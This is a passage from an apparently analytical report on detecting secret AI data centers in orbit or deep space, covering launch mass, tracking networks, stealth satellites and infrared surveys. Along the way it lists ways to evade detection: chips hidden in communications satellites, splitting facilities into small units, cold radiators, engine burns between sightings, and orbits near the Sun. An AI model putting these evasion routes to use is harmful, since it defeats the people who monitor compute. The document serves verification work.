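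No other country sends nearly as much mass to orbit as the United States. Aviation Week, citing McDowell's annual report, puts China's 2025 payloads at 338 tons and Russia's at 67. If every Chinese payload that year had been a data center, they would have totaled about 8 megawatts by Forethought's figure, or 24 megawatts at AI1's promised weight. On the same assumptions, Russia's would have totaled at most 5 megawatts.

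Smaller facilities are harder to rule out because the totals are uncertain. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* estimates the world's 2025 payload mass at 2,700 tonnes, about 500 tonnes less than McDowell's estimate. The two may count different things or estimate the masses of some satellites differently. Five hundred tonnes would be enough for 12 megawatts of computing by Forethought's figure, or 35 megawatts at AI1's promised weight.

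### Few rockets and few launch sites

SpaceX launches most of this mass. It made 170 of the 181 American launch attempts in 2025, 165 of them with Falcon 9, according to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*. BryceTech calculates that SpaceX launched 85 percent of the world's spacecraft. The next busiest launch provider, the Chinese state company CASC, made 68 launches, according to Satellite Today's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026).

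Launching 100 megawatts of hidden computing quickly would be hard even with Falcon 9. It carries about 17 tonnes of satellites per flight, so the 4,100 tonnes needed would take about 240 flights, more than it made in 2025. Starship could launch the same mass in 27 flights.

Starship began reaching orbit only in the autumn of 2026:

- **Flight 14.** It lifted off on September 28 and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, according to Kennedy (2026), in *Is Starmind Realistic?*. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Super Heavy booster arrives at pad* (2026) describes it as the first orbital launch of the rocket.
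- **Flight 15.** It lifted off on November 13 and released another 26 satellites, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026). The launch tower caught the returning upper stage after 22.5 hours, a first that Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) also reports. The booster came down offshore after SpaceX called off its catch for safety reasons.
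- **Flight 16.** A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), in *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*, gives December 16 as the earliest date and 26 more satellites as the cargo.

If a V3 satellite weighs the usual estimate of about two tonnes, each flight carried about 52 tonnes, a third of the payload in Forethought's scenario. SpaceX has now recovered both stages, but not yet on the same orbital flight. SpaceX would have to go from two orbital flights in an autumn to three a day to reach 1,095 flights a year.

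Launch sites are another limit. US regulators have approved or cleared 145 Starship launches a year, 25 from Texas and 120 from two sites in Florida. Forethought estimates that that many launches could deliver only about 0.5 gigawatts a year.

Other large rockets are further behind. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, and the company has shelved work on reusing the rocket's upper stage. In June 2026 the company was still planning New Glenn's return to flight, according to a Spaceflight Now headline. China's Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tonnes, will not fly before 2030.

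For the next few years, outsiders can track large computing facilities in orbit mainly by watching SpaceX and three Starship launch sites. This would work best for satellites SpaceX launches for customers, because it has to know their weight and size. But SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI and plans the largest orbital data centers itself, so outsiders can't rely on it in the same way to report on its own satellites.

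### What the mass does not reveal

Observers can estimate a rocket's maximum payload from its type, its orbit and whether its stages return. Forethought expects Starship to lift 200 tonnes if SpaceX throws both stages away, 180 if it recovers only the booster and 150 if it recovers both. A rocket may fly partly empty, however. Tracking its acceleration might help observers estimate the actual load, since the same engine accelerates a lighter load faster, but the operator can throttle the engine.

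Watching launches and counting mass doesn't show what a payload does. The December 2026 schedule that 林 describes includes three satellite missions for the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites. For each mission, the public knew the rocket and the approximate date, but not the cargo.

BryceTech found that spacecraft under 1,200 kilograms made up 98 percent of those launched in 2025 and 85 percent of the spacecraft mass. The heavier ones weighed only about 400 tonnes in total, so several hundred two-tonne computers would have stood out. Their weight will no longer set them apart once Starship is launching large numbers of Starlink V3 satellites, which are about as heavy as AI1 is supposed to be.

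#### Computers inside communications satellites

An owner could avoid launching separate data centers by putting the chips inside communications satellites. Turyshev considers this one of the more credible early uses of orbital computing, because the satellite already has the power, pointing and data links that a computer needs. It would also be hard to detect by counting mass, because a communications satellite needs a solar array, radiator and structure anyway, and only the chips and any extra cooling add weight.

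Forethought estimates that a Starlink V3 solar array produces about 50 kilowatts. If each satellite set aside 10 kilowatts for secret computing, 10,000 satellites would provide 100 megawatts. At 11 kilograms per kilowatt, the computers would add 110 kilograms to each satellite, about 5 percent of its mass. SpaceX launched 3,180 Starlink satellites in 2025 and 1,589 in the first half of 2026, according to Forrester (2026), in *SpaceX*. Those were smaller than V3, but launching 10,000 at the same rate would take just over three years.

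The satellites' total heat would not reveal the computers, and an owner could run the chips over the oceans, where few customers need the transmitters. But many employees would have to know about the plan, and computers scattered among thousands of satellites would be poorly suited to training a large AI model.

### When launches become routine

Counting mass works now because a large facility would make up much of the total mass launched. If launches become cheap and frequent, the same facility will be a small share of that total. The table shows the share a 100-megawatt facility would take at different Starship launch rates, assuming each flight carries 150 tonnes.

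| Starship launches per year | Total mass | 100 MW at 41 kg/kW | 100 MW at AI1's promised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 (current approvals) | 22,000 t | 19% | 7% |
| 1,095 (Forethought's slower scenario) | 164,000 t | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 (Forethought's faster scenario) | 1.5 million t | 0.3% | 0.1% |

At 10,000 launches a year, the 27 flights needed for a hidden 100-megawatt facility would amount to one day's launches. An observer could still count them, but a 1 percent error in the year's total mass would exceed the mass of the whole facility. Tracking mass would still be useful for detecting much larger facilities. By Forethought's figure, a hidden 10-gigawatt facility would take 27 percent of the year's mass at that launch rate.

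### Making the hardware in space

If people learn to build computers from material on the Moon or asteroids, launches from Earth will no longer limit how much computing is in space. Limits calculated from launched mass would start to be too low well before anyone could make everything there. In the middle estimate above, the solar array, radiator and structure make up 33 of the 44 kilograms per kilowatt, and they are much simpler to make than chips. A lunar factory that made only those parts would cut the mass launched from Earth for 100 megawatts from 4,400 tonnes to 1,100 tonnes.

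If the factory also made the racks, Earth would need to supply little more than the processors. Gaalema and colleagues say Nvidia's Rubin processor uses 1,800 watts, so 100 megawatts would run about 56,000 of them. If each weighed 200 grams in its package, they would weigh 11 tonnes in total and fit on one Falcon 9. An outsider would then learn more by counting the chips leaving factories on Earth than by adding up the mass of rocket payloads.

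Nobody is close to this yet. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk wrote that lunar factories and an electromagnetic launcher could send 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year. Even the lower figure is more than 100 times the world's average electricity use. The published demonstrations are far more modest:

- Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells from imitation lunar soil, in a laboratory on Earth.
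- An experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover made about 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023.
- NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission brought back about 122 grams of material from the asteroid Bennu in 2023.
- A test bed for making semiconductors flew on a Falcon 9 in July 2026, according to another Spaceflight Now headline.

Material that a factory in space gets from Earth is still counted, because it has to go up on a rocket. To build hardware that the count misses, a factory would have to mine and refine its own material, and no one has reported making a working solar panel, radiator or chip that way.

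Observers would probably have years of warning, because a lunar factory would need many heavy flights from Earth. Few rockets go that far today. Of the 227 orbital launch attempts that McDowell's log classifies for 2026, only two sent anything more than 150,000 kilometers from Earth. The log already has a category for launches from other worlds, but every spacecraft that has lifted off from the Moon was built on Earth.

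## Tracking networks and satellites that tried to stay hidden

A launch log records what went up, but knowing where a satellite is now requires tracking it. Militaries call the wider job of finding, tracking and characterizing objects in space "space domain awareness." The United States has tried to hide several satellites since 1990, with mixed results. An orbital data center would be harder to hide because most of it would be solar panels and radiators.

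### How trackers build a catalog

Trackers mostly use radar for low orbits and telescopes for high ones. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the satellite, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. A telescope relies on reflected sunlight. Sunlight is equally strong at every orbital height, so the light reaching the telescope weakens only with the square of the distance. A satellite 36,000 kilometers away is about 1,300 times fainter to a telescope than the same satellite at 1,000 kilometers, but 1.7 million times fainter to a radar. Telescopes also need a clear, dark sky and a sunlit satellite, while radar works through clouds and in daylight.

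An orbit takes six numbers to describe, and a single sighting rarely supplies them accurately. Trackers therefore combine many sightings:

1. A sensor records a short track of an object crossing its view.
2. Software compares the track with the predicted position of every object in the catalog.
3. If the track matches a known object, the software uses it to refine that object's orbit.
4. If nothing matches, analysts look for other unexplained tracks that fit the same orbit.
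5. Once they have a reliable orbit, they try to trace the object to a launch.

Satellites have to be tracked continually because atmospheric drag and the pressure of sunlight keep changing their orbits, and engines change them faster. If a satellite in low orbit speeds up by one meter per second, a day later it will be about 260 kilometers from its predicted position, and analysts will have to identify it again.

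Operators can also report where their own satellites are, and their measurements are often about ten times as accurate as outside tracking. This works only for active satellites, so sensors have to find all the dead ones and the debris, according to a document posted by the House Science Committee Democrats.

### Who keeps watch

The US military runs the Space Surveillance Network, a worldwide set of radars and telescopes. One of its most sensitive radars is Space Fence, on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, which began operating in 2020. The military's catalog held more than 45,000 objects in June 2024, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Space Situational Awareness* (2024). Jonathan's Space Pages lists fewer, with 34,641 objects in orbit on September 17, 2026, including 16,810 working satellites and 11,170 pieces of debris. The military probably tracks many objects it has not yet traced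 to a launch.

Other countries have their own networks, so a government can't hide a satellite just by leaving it out of its own catalog. Russia has a telescope station called Okno in the mountains of Tajikistan. China uses at least 10 satellites to watch others in orbit, in addition to its ground sensors, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). Germany's TIRA radar can make images of satellites, and France's GRAVES radar searches low orbits. French officials said in 2007 that GRAVES had found 20 to 30 satellites missing from the catalog the United States publishes.

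Companies track satellites too. LeoLabs runs radars, and ExoAnalytic has about 400 telescopes. In October 2026 the Space Force chose six tracking companies for a commercial reserve, as Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet*.

The United States is also building a civilian system, TraCSS, to help operators avoid collisions. Its catalog combines military data, NASA-derived estimates and information that operators and governments volunteer, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Satellite Catalog (TraCSS Cat) Specification* (2026). More than 70 satellite owners and operators had joined by August 2026, but Jewett's *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (2026) reports that the system was still a pilot project.

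### The smallest object they can follow

Trackers can usually follow objects about 10 centimeters across in low orbit and about a meter across near geostationary orbit. Space Fence can detect somewhat smaller ones. The 800-square-meter data center that Boley and colleagues modeled has about 100,000 times the area of a 10-centimeter disk and about 1,000 times that of a one-meter disk.

Even a large object can escape detection by some sensors. During a 1994 search for debris, telescopes easily detected object 81214, which several sensitive radars could not track. One radar measured its apparent area as 0.3 square centimeters. Allen Thomson, who describes the case in *A Stealth Satellite Sourcebook* (2016), guesses that it was a stray fiberglass panel. He argues that a satellite designed to evade one kind of sensor may be easy for another to detect, and that a satellite in low orbit passes many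 kinds.

Trackers sometimes lose small, inert satellites that nobody is trying to hide. The US Air Force launched S73-7, a 66-centimeter balloon, in 1974, and trackers lost it in the 1970s and again in the 1990s. *'Lost' satellite found after orbiting undetected for 25 years* reports that Space Force data eventually revealed it.

### Misty

The best-documented attempt to hide a satellite began in 1990, when the space shuttle Atlantis released a secret payload called USA 53. Jeffrey Richelson's history of CIA technology, excerpted in the National Security Archive's *The Spy Satellite So Stealthy that the Senate Couldn't Kill It* (2004), identifies it as a stealth imaging satellite code-named Misty. The CIA wanted to protect it from Soviet antisatellite weapons, and an agency study concluded that Soviet radars and cameras were unlikely to track it. The program was so secret that its managers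 did not consult the Naval Research Laboratory, whose engineers had experience tracking satellites and might have disagreed with the study.

Ted Molczan, a Canadian hobbyist, had organized observers in the far north to watch the shuttle's unusual route. They saw the satellite from March 2 to 4, about 260 kilometers up and as bright as magnitude −1, before it disappeared. Soviet media reported debris in its orbit and suggested that the satellite had exploded.

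In October, three European amateurs, Russell Eberst, Pierre Neirinck and Daniel Karcher, found an unknown object 811 kilometers up. Molczan identified it from the plane of its orbit. Earth's bulge at the equator makes orbital planes turn slowly, at a rate that depends on the orbit's height and tilt. The plane of the satellite's original orbit turned about 4.1 degrees a day and the unknown object's about 2.8, so the two lined up only about once every nine months. Traced backward, they lined up on March 7, the day the Soviets had detected the debris. The satellite had apparently moved to a new orbit that day, and the debris may have been a deliberate distraction.

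The amateurs lost the satellite when it moved again in early November, within days of their findings becoming public. Molczan later discovered that Eberst had unknowingly seen it three times in 1996 and 1997, when it was faint. In a message that Thomson reproduces, Molczan suggests that its operators at first hid it only from known Russian tracking stations, and later from the amateurs as well. The satellite may also have moved in November because the new orbit was better for photographing Iraq before the Gulf War, but that would not explain why such a large satellite became faint.

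Oberhaus and Mele (2019) write instead, in *The Amateur Astronomers Who Hunt Spy Satellites*, that nobody made a confirmed sighting after the first night. But Molczan's 1990 report includes an orbit from that autumn, and Richelson also describes the later tracking, so the account that includes later sightings is probably right.

### A decoy and an unannounced satellite

In May 1999 the United States launched USA 144, and amateurs began tracking an object from the launch in an orbit 2,700 to 3,100 kilometers high. Molczan noticed that sunlight was pushing the object more strongly than it would push a normal satellite. He calculated that it had a mass of only a few hundred kilograms and about 0.1 square meters of area per kilogram, 10 to 20 times as much as a typical payload. He suspected that it was debris or a decoy and that the real satellite, a second Misty, was in a lower orbit.

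This test would work less well on data centers. SpaceX's AI1 satellite would have about 0.3 square meters of solar array per kilogram if it weighs the promised two tonnes. Sunlight would therefore accelerate a real AI1 even more than it did Molczan's suspected decoy.

The United States went further with a satellite reportedly called Prowler, whose existence it never acknowledged. The shuttle apparently released it in November 1990 along with a secret communications satellite that served as cover. Prowler was reportedly meant to approach and inspect other countries' satellites in high orbits. In July 1998 the amateurs Ed Cannon and Mike McCants found an unidentified object near geostationary orbit. Prowler became the most likely match as observers traced more of the objects around it to known launches. SatTrackCam (2011) suggests that amateurs noticed it only after it had retired to a disposal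 orbit, which would mean it stayed hidden for its whole working life.

### Satellites with secret orbits

Most secret satellites are easier to find, because their owners announce the launch and withhold only the orbit and the purpose. The US military's public catalog leaves out their orbits, but Christy notes that McCants publishes data from amateurs almost daily. By 2019 amateurs were following more than 360 satellites, rocket bodies and other objects in secret orbits, according to Oberhaus and Mele.

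Amateur observers start with the launch warnings for ships and aircraft, which show the rocket's direction. Earlier launches of the same type suggest where the satellite will go next. An observer with binoculars then picks two stars about half a degree apart near the expected path and times the satellite with a stopwatch as it passes between them. At a distance of 1,000 kilometers, the pass takes little more than a second. Several timings are enough for software to refine the orbit.

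Finding a satellite this way can take weeks. SpaceX launched USA 276 for the US government in May 2017, and the Dutch amateur Leo Barhorst found it about three weeks later, according to The Space Review. Observers can lose a satellite again if it maneuvers. In *Observing Man-Made Spacecraft*, Maley (2022) reproduces a message announcing that he had recovered one lost spy satellite, USA 186, in June 2016.

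Amateurs can sometimes also check a satellite's supposed purpose. Felix Schöfbänker, an Austrian with a 14-inch telescope, photographed USA 290, which others suspected was one of the large KH-11 spy satellites. According to The New York Sun's *Amateur Stargazer Spots Secret U.S. Military Spacecraft With Small Telescope*, it differed from the known satellites he had photographed.

| Satellite | What its owner hid | What outsiders learned |
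|---|---|---|
| Misty (USA 53) | Orbit, purpose and whether it still worked | Found within days, lost, found after seven months and lost again |
| USA 144 | Orbit and purpose | Tracked a probable decoy, but not the satellite itself |
| Prowler | Existence | Found an object after almost eight years and identified it later |
| USA 276 | Orbit and purpose | Found its orbit in about three weeks |
| USA 290 | Orbit and purpose | Photographed its shape |

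These cases may make secrecy look harder than it is, because they include only satellites that outsiders found. But each case involves only a few satellites, while a 100-megawatt data center made of AI1s would need about 830. If trackers recognized one, they might search for the rest.

A secret orbit would also help a data center less than it helps a spy satellite. A country that knows when a spy satellite will pass overhead can hide its weapons beforehand. A data center does the same work whether or not anyone knows its position, so its owner would mainly want to hide that it exists or what it is for.

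### Could a shield hide a data center?

Two weeks after Misty's launch, three inventors applied for a patent on an inflatable cone that would hide a satellite from sensors on the ground. In *Satellite signature suppression shield*, Eldridge, McKechnie and Hefley (1994) describe a cone of thin plastic film coated with gold or aluminum. It points at the observer and reflects radar and light into space. They estimate it would cut a satellite's radar and infrared signatures by a factor of 10 to 100 and its visible signature by a factor of 1,000. No public evidence connects the patent to Misty.

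For low orbits, the inventors recommend a cone with a 40-degree angle at its tip. A cone wide enough to cover the 70-meter AI1 would be about 96 meters tall, while their designs are typically no more than a dozen or so meters across. Even dimmed a hundredfold, AI1's radiator would measure about 580 janskys face on from 1,000 kilometers, about 14 times as bright as the star Vega. As with a cold screen, the heat would still escape from the uncovered side.

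A 1995 US Air Force study, which Thomson excerpts, judged that stealth satellites would not be worth their extra cost. It noted that solar panels are large and cannot always turn to the least visible angle. That problem would be worse for a data center, which needs much more power than a spy satellite. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the projected cost of a third Misty stealth spy satellite had risen from $5 billion to almost $9.5 billion. Wikiwand's *USA 53* cites a 2007 news report that the director of national intelligence had canceled the program.

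### Inspecting a satellite up close

Caddy and colleagues note that even the Hubble Space Telescope cannot resolve details on a geostationary satellite. Since 2014, the United States has flown inspection satellites near geostationary orbit under a program called GSSAP. They drift past other satellites and photograph them from much closer.

Companies now take similar pictures in low orbit. *True Anomaly Details ‘Space Pursuit’ in Victus Haze Mission* (Jewett, 2026) reports that two private spacecraft pursued each other in July 2026 during a military exercise called Victus Haze. One of them, Jackal-0004, maneuvered near another spacecraft and photographed it, according to Aviation Week's *True Anomaly Eyes Next Trials After Jackal’s Victus Haze Outing* (2026).

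The same month, the defense company Anduril launched a tracking satellite better suited to detecting heat. TechSpot's *Anduril's first satellite has night vision for catching rivals sneaking around* (2026) describes Anduril-216 as about the size of an oven, with a thermal infrared sensor and two visible-light cameras. The sensor can follow satellites through Earth's shadow, where a data center's heat best shows whether its computers are running. Anduril says the sensor can take detailed images at close range, but by mid-November the company had released only a picture of the Moon.

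From 10 kilometers away, a heat sensor with a 10-centimeter lens could distinguish details a little over a meter across. That would be enough to separate AI1's radiator from its solar array and measure the temperature of each. A 10-degree error in the radiator's temperature would change the estimate of its power by only about 12 percent, though the inspector would have to see both faces of the radiator or assume they are equally warm. A close photograph might also show large antennas, which would suggest some of the power goes to radio transmitters.

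Inspection satellites can't easily move between orbits. Tilting a low orbit by 10 degrees takes a change in velocity of about 1.3 kilometers per second, more than many small satellites can manage. An inspection satellite could still photograph others as they crossed its path, but most encounters would last only seconds.

### Tracking a million satellites

The FCC has authorized up to one million Starmind satellites, about 29 times as many objects as Jonathan's Space Pages lists in orbit today. Each would be large and easy to detect, but telling them apart would be much harder. SpaceX's representative layout puts about 250,000 satellites into each of four narrow altitude bands. If one satellite sped up by a meter per second without warning, a day later about 85 others in its band would be closer to its predicted position than it was. Most would be traveling in different directions, which would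 help trackers sort them out.

Starlink satellites made about 144,000 moves to avoid collisions in the six months to May 2025, or roughly 40 per satellite each year. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than 100,000 moves a day. Newly launched satellites are already difficult to track. Herzer, Eppich and colleagues, who are members of a Space Force tracking unit, report that the growth in launches carrying many satellites has required new software and procedures to keep track of every one.

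Trackers would therefore depend heavily on SpaceX for the positions of its satellites. Starlink already accounts for three-quarters of the active satellites that can maneuver. Outsiders could check SpaceX's data by tracking a sample, and a satellite missing from the company's list would produce tracks that matched no satellite on it. This works only if outside networks can follow enough of the fleet to notice such tracks.

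Close inspection would also have to rely on sampling. An inspector that photographed 20 satellites a day would need 137 years to get through a million, but ten inspectors could check 1 percent of the fleet in 50 days.

SpaceX would have little reason to hide the existence or orbit of a satellite in such a fleet. The 830 satellites needed for 100 megawatts would be less than 0.1% of the fleet. They could appear in every catalog, and in the register that governments keep of their space objects, without outsiders knowing whose computations they were running.

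### Out to the Moon

Tracking is much weaker beyond geostationary orbit. A sphere around Earth that reaches the Moon has about 750 times the volume of one that reaches geostationary orbit, and far fewer sensors search it. A satellite's radar echo is about 20 billion times weaker at the Moon's distance than at 1,000 kilometers. Orbits near the Moon are also harder to predict, because the Moon and Earth both pull strongly on the satellite and small errors can grow quickly.

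A large data center would still be visible to a telescope pointed at the right place. At the Moon's distance, Boley and colleagues' 800-square-meter model satellite would appear at about magnitude 13.6 when half lit, within reach of a good amateur telescope. Close to the Moon, the glare could hide it, and it would dim sharply in visible light as its lit side turned away.

Infrared sensors avoid the second problem. *Infrared Sensing for Space-Based Space Domain Awareness* (Wright, Gordon and colleagues) modeled a one-meter object 60,000 kilometers from a sensor in space. Adding one kilowatt of internal heat warmed the object by about 50 degrees and made it almost four times brighter between 5 and 6.4 micrometers. But once the telescope's opening warmed to 61 K, the telescope's own glow matched the object's. Anduril says its sensor could eventually work near the Moon but has not tested it there.

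Launch monitoring makes up for some of this weakness, since few rockets travel that far. Even so, people can lose track of what those rockets leave behind. In January 2022 Bill Gray, who writes software for tracking asteroids, predicted that a discarded rocket stage would hit the Moon on March 4. He first identified it as part of a SpaceX Falcon 9. In February he corrected this to a Chinese lunar mission launched in 2014, which China's foreign ministry denied. The stage hit the Moon as predicted, and a team led by the University of Arizona later concluded from its color and motion that it was Chinese.

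## What infrared asteroid surveys could find across the solar system

Beyond the Moon, telescopes that search for asteroids are the most likely to notice a warm machine. Astronomers know how faint an object these telescopes can detect and roughly how much heat an asteroid gives off, so they can use asteroids to judge how hard it would be to find a computer of a given power.

### How much heat an asteroid gives off

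A dark asteroid gives off nearly all the sunlight it receives as heat. If its diameter is D meters and its distance from the Sun is r astronomical units, its heat output in watts is about:

P = 1,361 × (πD² / 4) / r²

*The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023) models the number of near-Earth asteroids, which come within 1.3 AU of the Sun. The last column below gives an estimate, based on this model, of how many are at least as large as the asteroid in the second column.

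| Heat output | Dark asteroid 1 AU from the Sun | Dark asteroid 5 AU from the Sun | Near-Earth asteroids at least as large as in column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 31 m wide | 150 m | 1.1 million |
| 21 MW | 140 m | 700 m | 25,000 |
| 100 MW | 310 m | 1.5 km | 7,000 |
| 1 GW | 970 m | 4.8 km | 1,000 |

A one-gigawatt computer, equal to about 8,300 AI1 satellites, would therefore resemble few near-Earth asteroids, and astronomers have already found more than 90 percent of the asteroids that large. A one-megawatt computer would resemble about a million asteroids, most of them undiscovered.

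The table counts only the heat from the computer. A solar-powered facility with AI1's proportions would give off almost five times as much heat, because its solar array also radiates. At one gigawatt of computing, it would match an asteroid about 2.1 kilometers wide.

### WISE and NEOWISE

NASA launched the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) on December 14, 2009. It had a 40-centimeter telescope and flew in a sun-synchronous orbit along the line between day and night. *Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics* (2015) explains that WISE always pointed away from Earth, so each orbit scanned a strip of sky about three-quarters of a degree wide. As Earth moved around the Sun, the strips covered the whole sky.

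The WISE telescope observed at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometers. Frozen hydrogen kept it cold enough to use the two longer wavelengths until the supply ran out on August 6, 2010, according to *Response to "An empirical examination of WISE/NEOWISE asteroid analysis and results"* (2018). WISE continued observing at the two shorter wavelengths until February 2011, then NASA put it into hibernation.

During this first mission WISE detected more than 158,000 asteroids, about 34,000 of them new, according to *Space-Based Thermal Infrared Studies of Asteroids* (2015). In 2013 NASA reactivated the spacecraft as NEOWISE to look for near-Earth objects. *Initial Performance of the NEOWISE Reactivation Mission* (2014) found the quality of its data almost unchanged after 32 months of hibernation. The survey ended on July 31, 2024, because the spacecraft's orbit was decaying, and it burned up in the atmosphere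 that November.

### NEO Surveyor

NASA's replacement is the Near-Earth Object Surveyor, the first infrared space telescope built specifically to find hazardous asteroids. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) gives a launch date of no earlier than September 2027. In October 2026, NASA announced that the telescope's sunshade was ready.

The spacecraft will orbit near L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth toward the Sun. Its 50-centimeter telescope will observe in two bands at once, 4 to 5.2 and 6 to 10 micrometers. The sunshade and three black radiators will keep the telescope below 57 K without coolant that could run out. At that temperature, the main source of unwanted light in the longer band is warm dust between the planets.

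NEO Surveyor's main task is to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 meters within five years. Mainzer and colleagues think it could find 90 percent in 10 to 12 years. Since a 140-meter asteroid at 1 AU gives off about 21 megawatts, the survey should also detect many computers in similar orbits that give off as much power.

### The Rubin Observatory

The Rubin Observatory detects reflected sunlight instead of heat. *Astronomers just began the largest cosmic time-lapse in history* (Moskowitz, 2026) reports that its camera scans the whole southern sky every few nights. Rubin officially began its ten-year survey at the end of June 2026.

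Rubin Observatory had already found over 11,000 new asteroids in about six weeks of test observations, including 33 near-Earth objects and about 380 objects beyond Neptune. Its team expects to find that many every two to three nights in the survey's early years. Astronomers know of about 40 percent of the near-Earth objects larger than 140 meters, and Rubin should raise that to around 70 percent.

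### How far away a gigawatt would be visible

The next table gives the brightness of a one-gigawatt source at 330 K (57 °C) that emits evenly in all directions. A perfectly emitting sphere at that temperature would have to be about 690 meters wide to radiate one gigawatt. The last column is for a sphere of that size that reflects about 5 percent of sunlight, as a dark asteroid does, and is opposite the Sun in the observer's sky. One millijansky (mJy) is a thousandth of a jansky.

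| Distance from telescope | At 12 micrometers | At 8 micrometers | At 4.6 micrometers | Visible magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 AU | 1,000 mJy | 560 mJy | 52 mJy | 15 |
| 1 AU | 10 mJy | 5.6 mJy | 0.52 mJy | 21 |
| 5 AU | 0.41 mJy | 0.22 mJy | 0.021 mJy | 27 |
| 30 AU | 0.012 mJy | 0.006 mJy | 0.0006 mJy | 35 |
| **Faintest detectable** | About 3 mJy (WISE) | 0.11–0.28 mJy (NEO Surveyor) | About 0.3 mJy (NEOWISE), 0.065–0.12 mJy (NEO Surveyor) | About 24 (Rubin) |

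WISE could detect stars down to about 1 millijansky at 12 micrometers by combining eight or more exposures. An asteroid moves between exposures, so it has to be bright enough to show up in each one, which raises the limit to about 3 millijanskys. NEO Surveyor's limits vary because interplanetary dust glows more brightly in directions closer to the Sun.

WISE could have detected the gigawatt source from about 1.9 AU. After the telescope lost its coolant, its range fell to about 1.3 AU, because a 330 K object emits much less light at 4.6 micrometers than at 12. NEO Surveyor should detect the source from 4.5 to 7.1 AU, far enough to reach Jupiter's orbit. A formula from the blog ToughSF gave 19 or 60 AU for the same source, depending on the assumed sensitivity.

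Rubin's range would be only about 2.3 AU. Sunlight weakens on its way to the machine and again, after reflection, on its way back. The machine's own heat weakens only on its way to the telescope, so the advantage of infrared telescopes grows with distance.

Detection range grows with the square root of power, so NEO Surveyor could detect a one-megawatt source only within 0.14 to 0.22 AU, or about 21 to 34 million kilometers. Splitting a large facility into many small units would therefore make each unit much harder to find. A colder radiator would also be harder to find, because it would emit mostly at wavelengths longer than NEO Surveyor can observe.

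### Why one detection is not enough

A single image gives an object's direction and brightness, but not its distance. A one-gigawatt source 5 AU away looks exactly as bright as a 40-megawatt source at 1 AU. To tell them apart, astronomers need the object's orbit, which takes several sightings:

1. NEO Surveyor takes six 30-second exposures of a patch of sky, which software combines into one image.
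2. It returns to the patch until it has four such images over six to nine hours.
3. Software subtracts the images from one another to remove the stars, then links the dots that moved into a short track.
4. The telescope observes the same region again about 13 days later.
5. The Minor Planet Center, which keeps the world's catalog of asteroids, links at least two short tracks and calculates an orbit.

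The fifth step can go wrong when many objects are close together. Mainzer and colleagues expect main-belt asteroids, which orbit between Mars and Jupiter, to outnumber near-Earth objects by about 1,000 to 1 in NEO Surveyor's images of the sky near the plane of Earth's orbit. They expect most of the confusion to clear up after the first year, once the survey has recorded the main-belt asteroids repeatedly.

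WISE typically observed an asteroid 10 to 12 times within about 36 hours, so telescopes on the ground had to find it again to determine its orbit reliably. This worked for asteroids, but it would fail for a machine that was bright in the infrared and too dark for those telescopes to see.

A machine could also fire an engine between sightings, which could keep software from linking them. A light, solar-powered machine would drift off course even without an engine. If it had AI1's implied 0.3 square meters of solar array per kilogram, sunlight would push it about 29,000 kilometers from a rock's path in 75 days. From 1 AU away, that shift would span about 40 arcseconds, roughly a hundred times NEO Surveyor's measurement error. In an orbit calculation, part of this push could look like slightly weaker solar gravity, but over months the remaining deviation should show that the object is much lighter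 than rock.

### Where the surveys do not look

NEO Surveyor will search between 45 and 120 degrees from the Sun and up to 40 degrees above and below the plane of Earth's orbit, which is about 27 percent of the sky at any one time. As the spacecraft moves around the Sun, it will see most of the rest of the band within 40 degrees of the plane, but its regular survey will not cover the sky outside that band. An object in a steeply tilted orbit around the Sun crosses the band twice per orbit. At 30 AU, where an orbit takes 164 years, the crossings can be decades apart.

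The region closest to the Sun may be a better hiding place. NEO Surveyor cannot point within 45 degrees of the Sun, so it would never find a machine in a circular orbit within 0.7 AU. Sunlight at 0.5 AU is also four times as strong as at Earth, so a solar array would need only a quarter of the area to produce the same power, though keeping the chips cool would be harder.

Even very large objects can go unnoticed in crowded parts of the sky. In October 2026 Matthew Holman of the Center for Astrophysics found 2026 ED138 in Rubin's data. It is roughly 1,000 kilometers wide and 46 AU away, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory reveals its first dwarf planet candidate in our solar system* (2026). Murtagh, Chandler and colleagues then traced it through images taken over 89 years (*A Century-Long Archival Search and Analysis of the Rubin Observatory-Discovered Dwarf Planet*, 2026). Nobody had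 recognized it because it was far to the south and close to the plane of our galaxy, where stars crowd the images.

At that size and distance, 2026 ED138 absorbs and re-emits roughly 500 gigawatts, but its surface is only about 41 K. Almost all of that heat leaves at wavelengths that neither WISE nor NEO Surveyor could detect, so the object was not easy to find despite its size and total heat.

Once astronomers know an object's orbit, they can look for it in old images, as they did for 2026 ED138. The owner of a hidden machine would therefore have to consider every past survey as well as future ones. WISE's images are public, and NEO Surveyor's will be released every six months. Outsiders can search Rubin's data too, but Rubin Observatory's *Guidance for submitting Rubin (X05) Solar System discoveries to the MPC* (2026) requires the observatory to approve their finds before the Minor Planet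 Center will consider them. The observatory gives priority to unusual and urgent objects and asks people to hold back most finds from its nightly alerts until the team understands the error rate.

### How temperature could expose a machine

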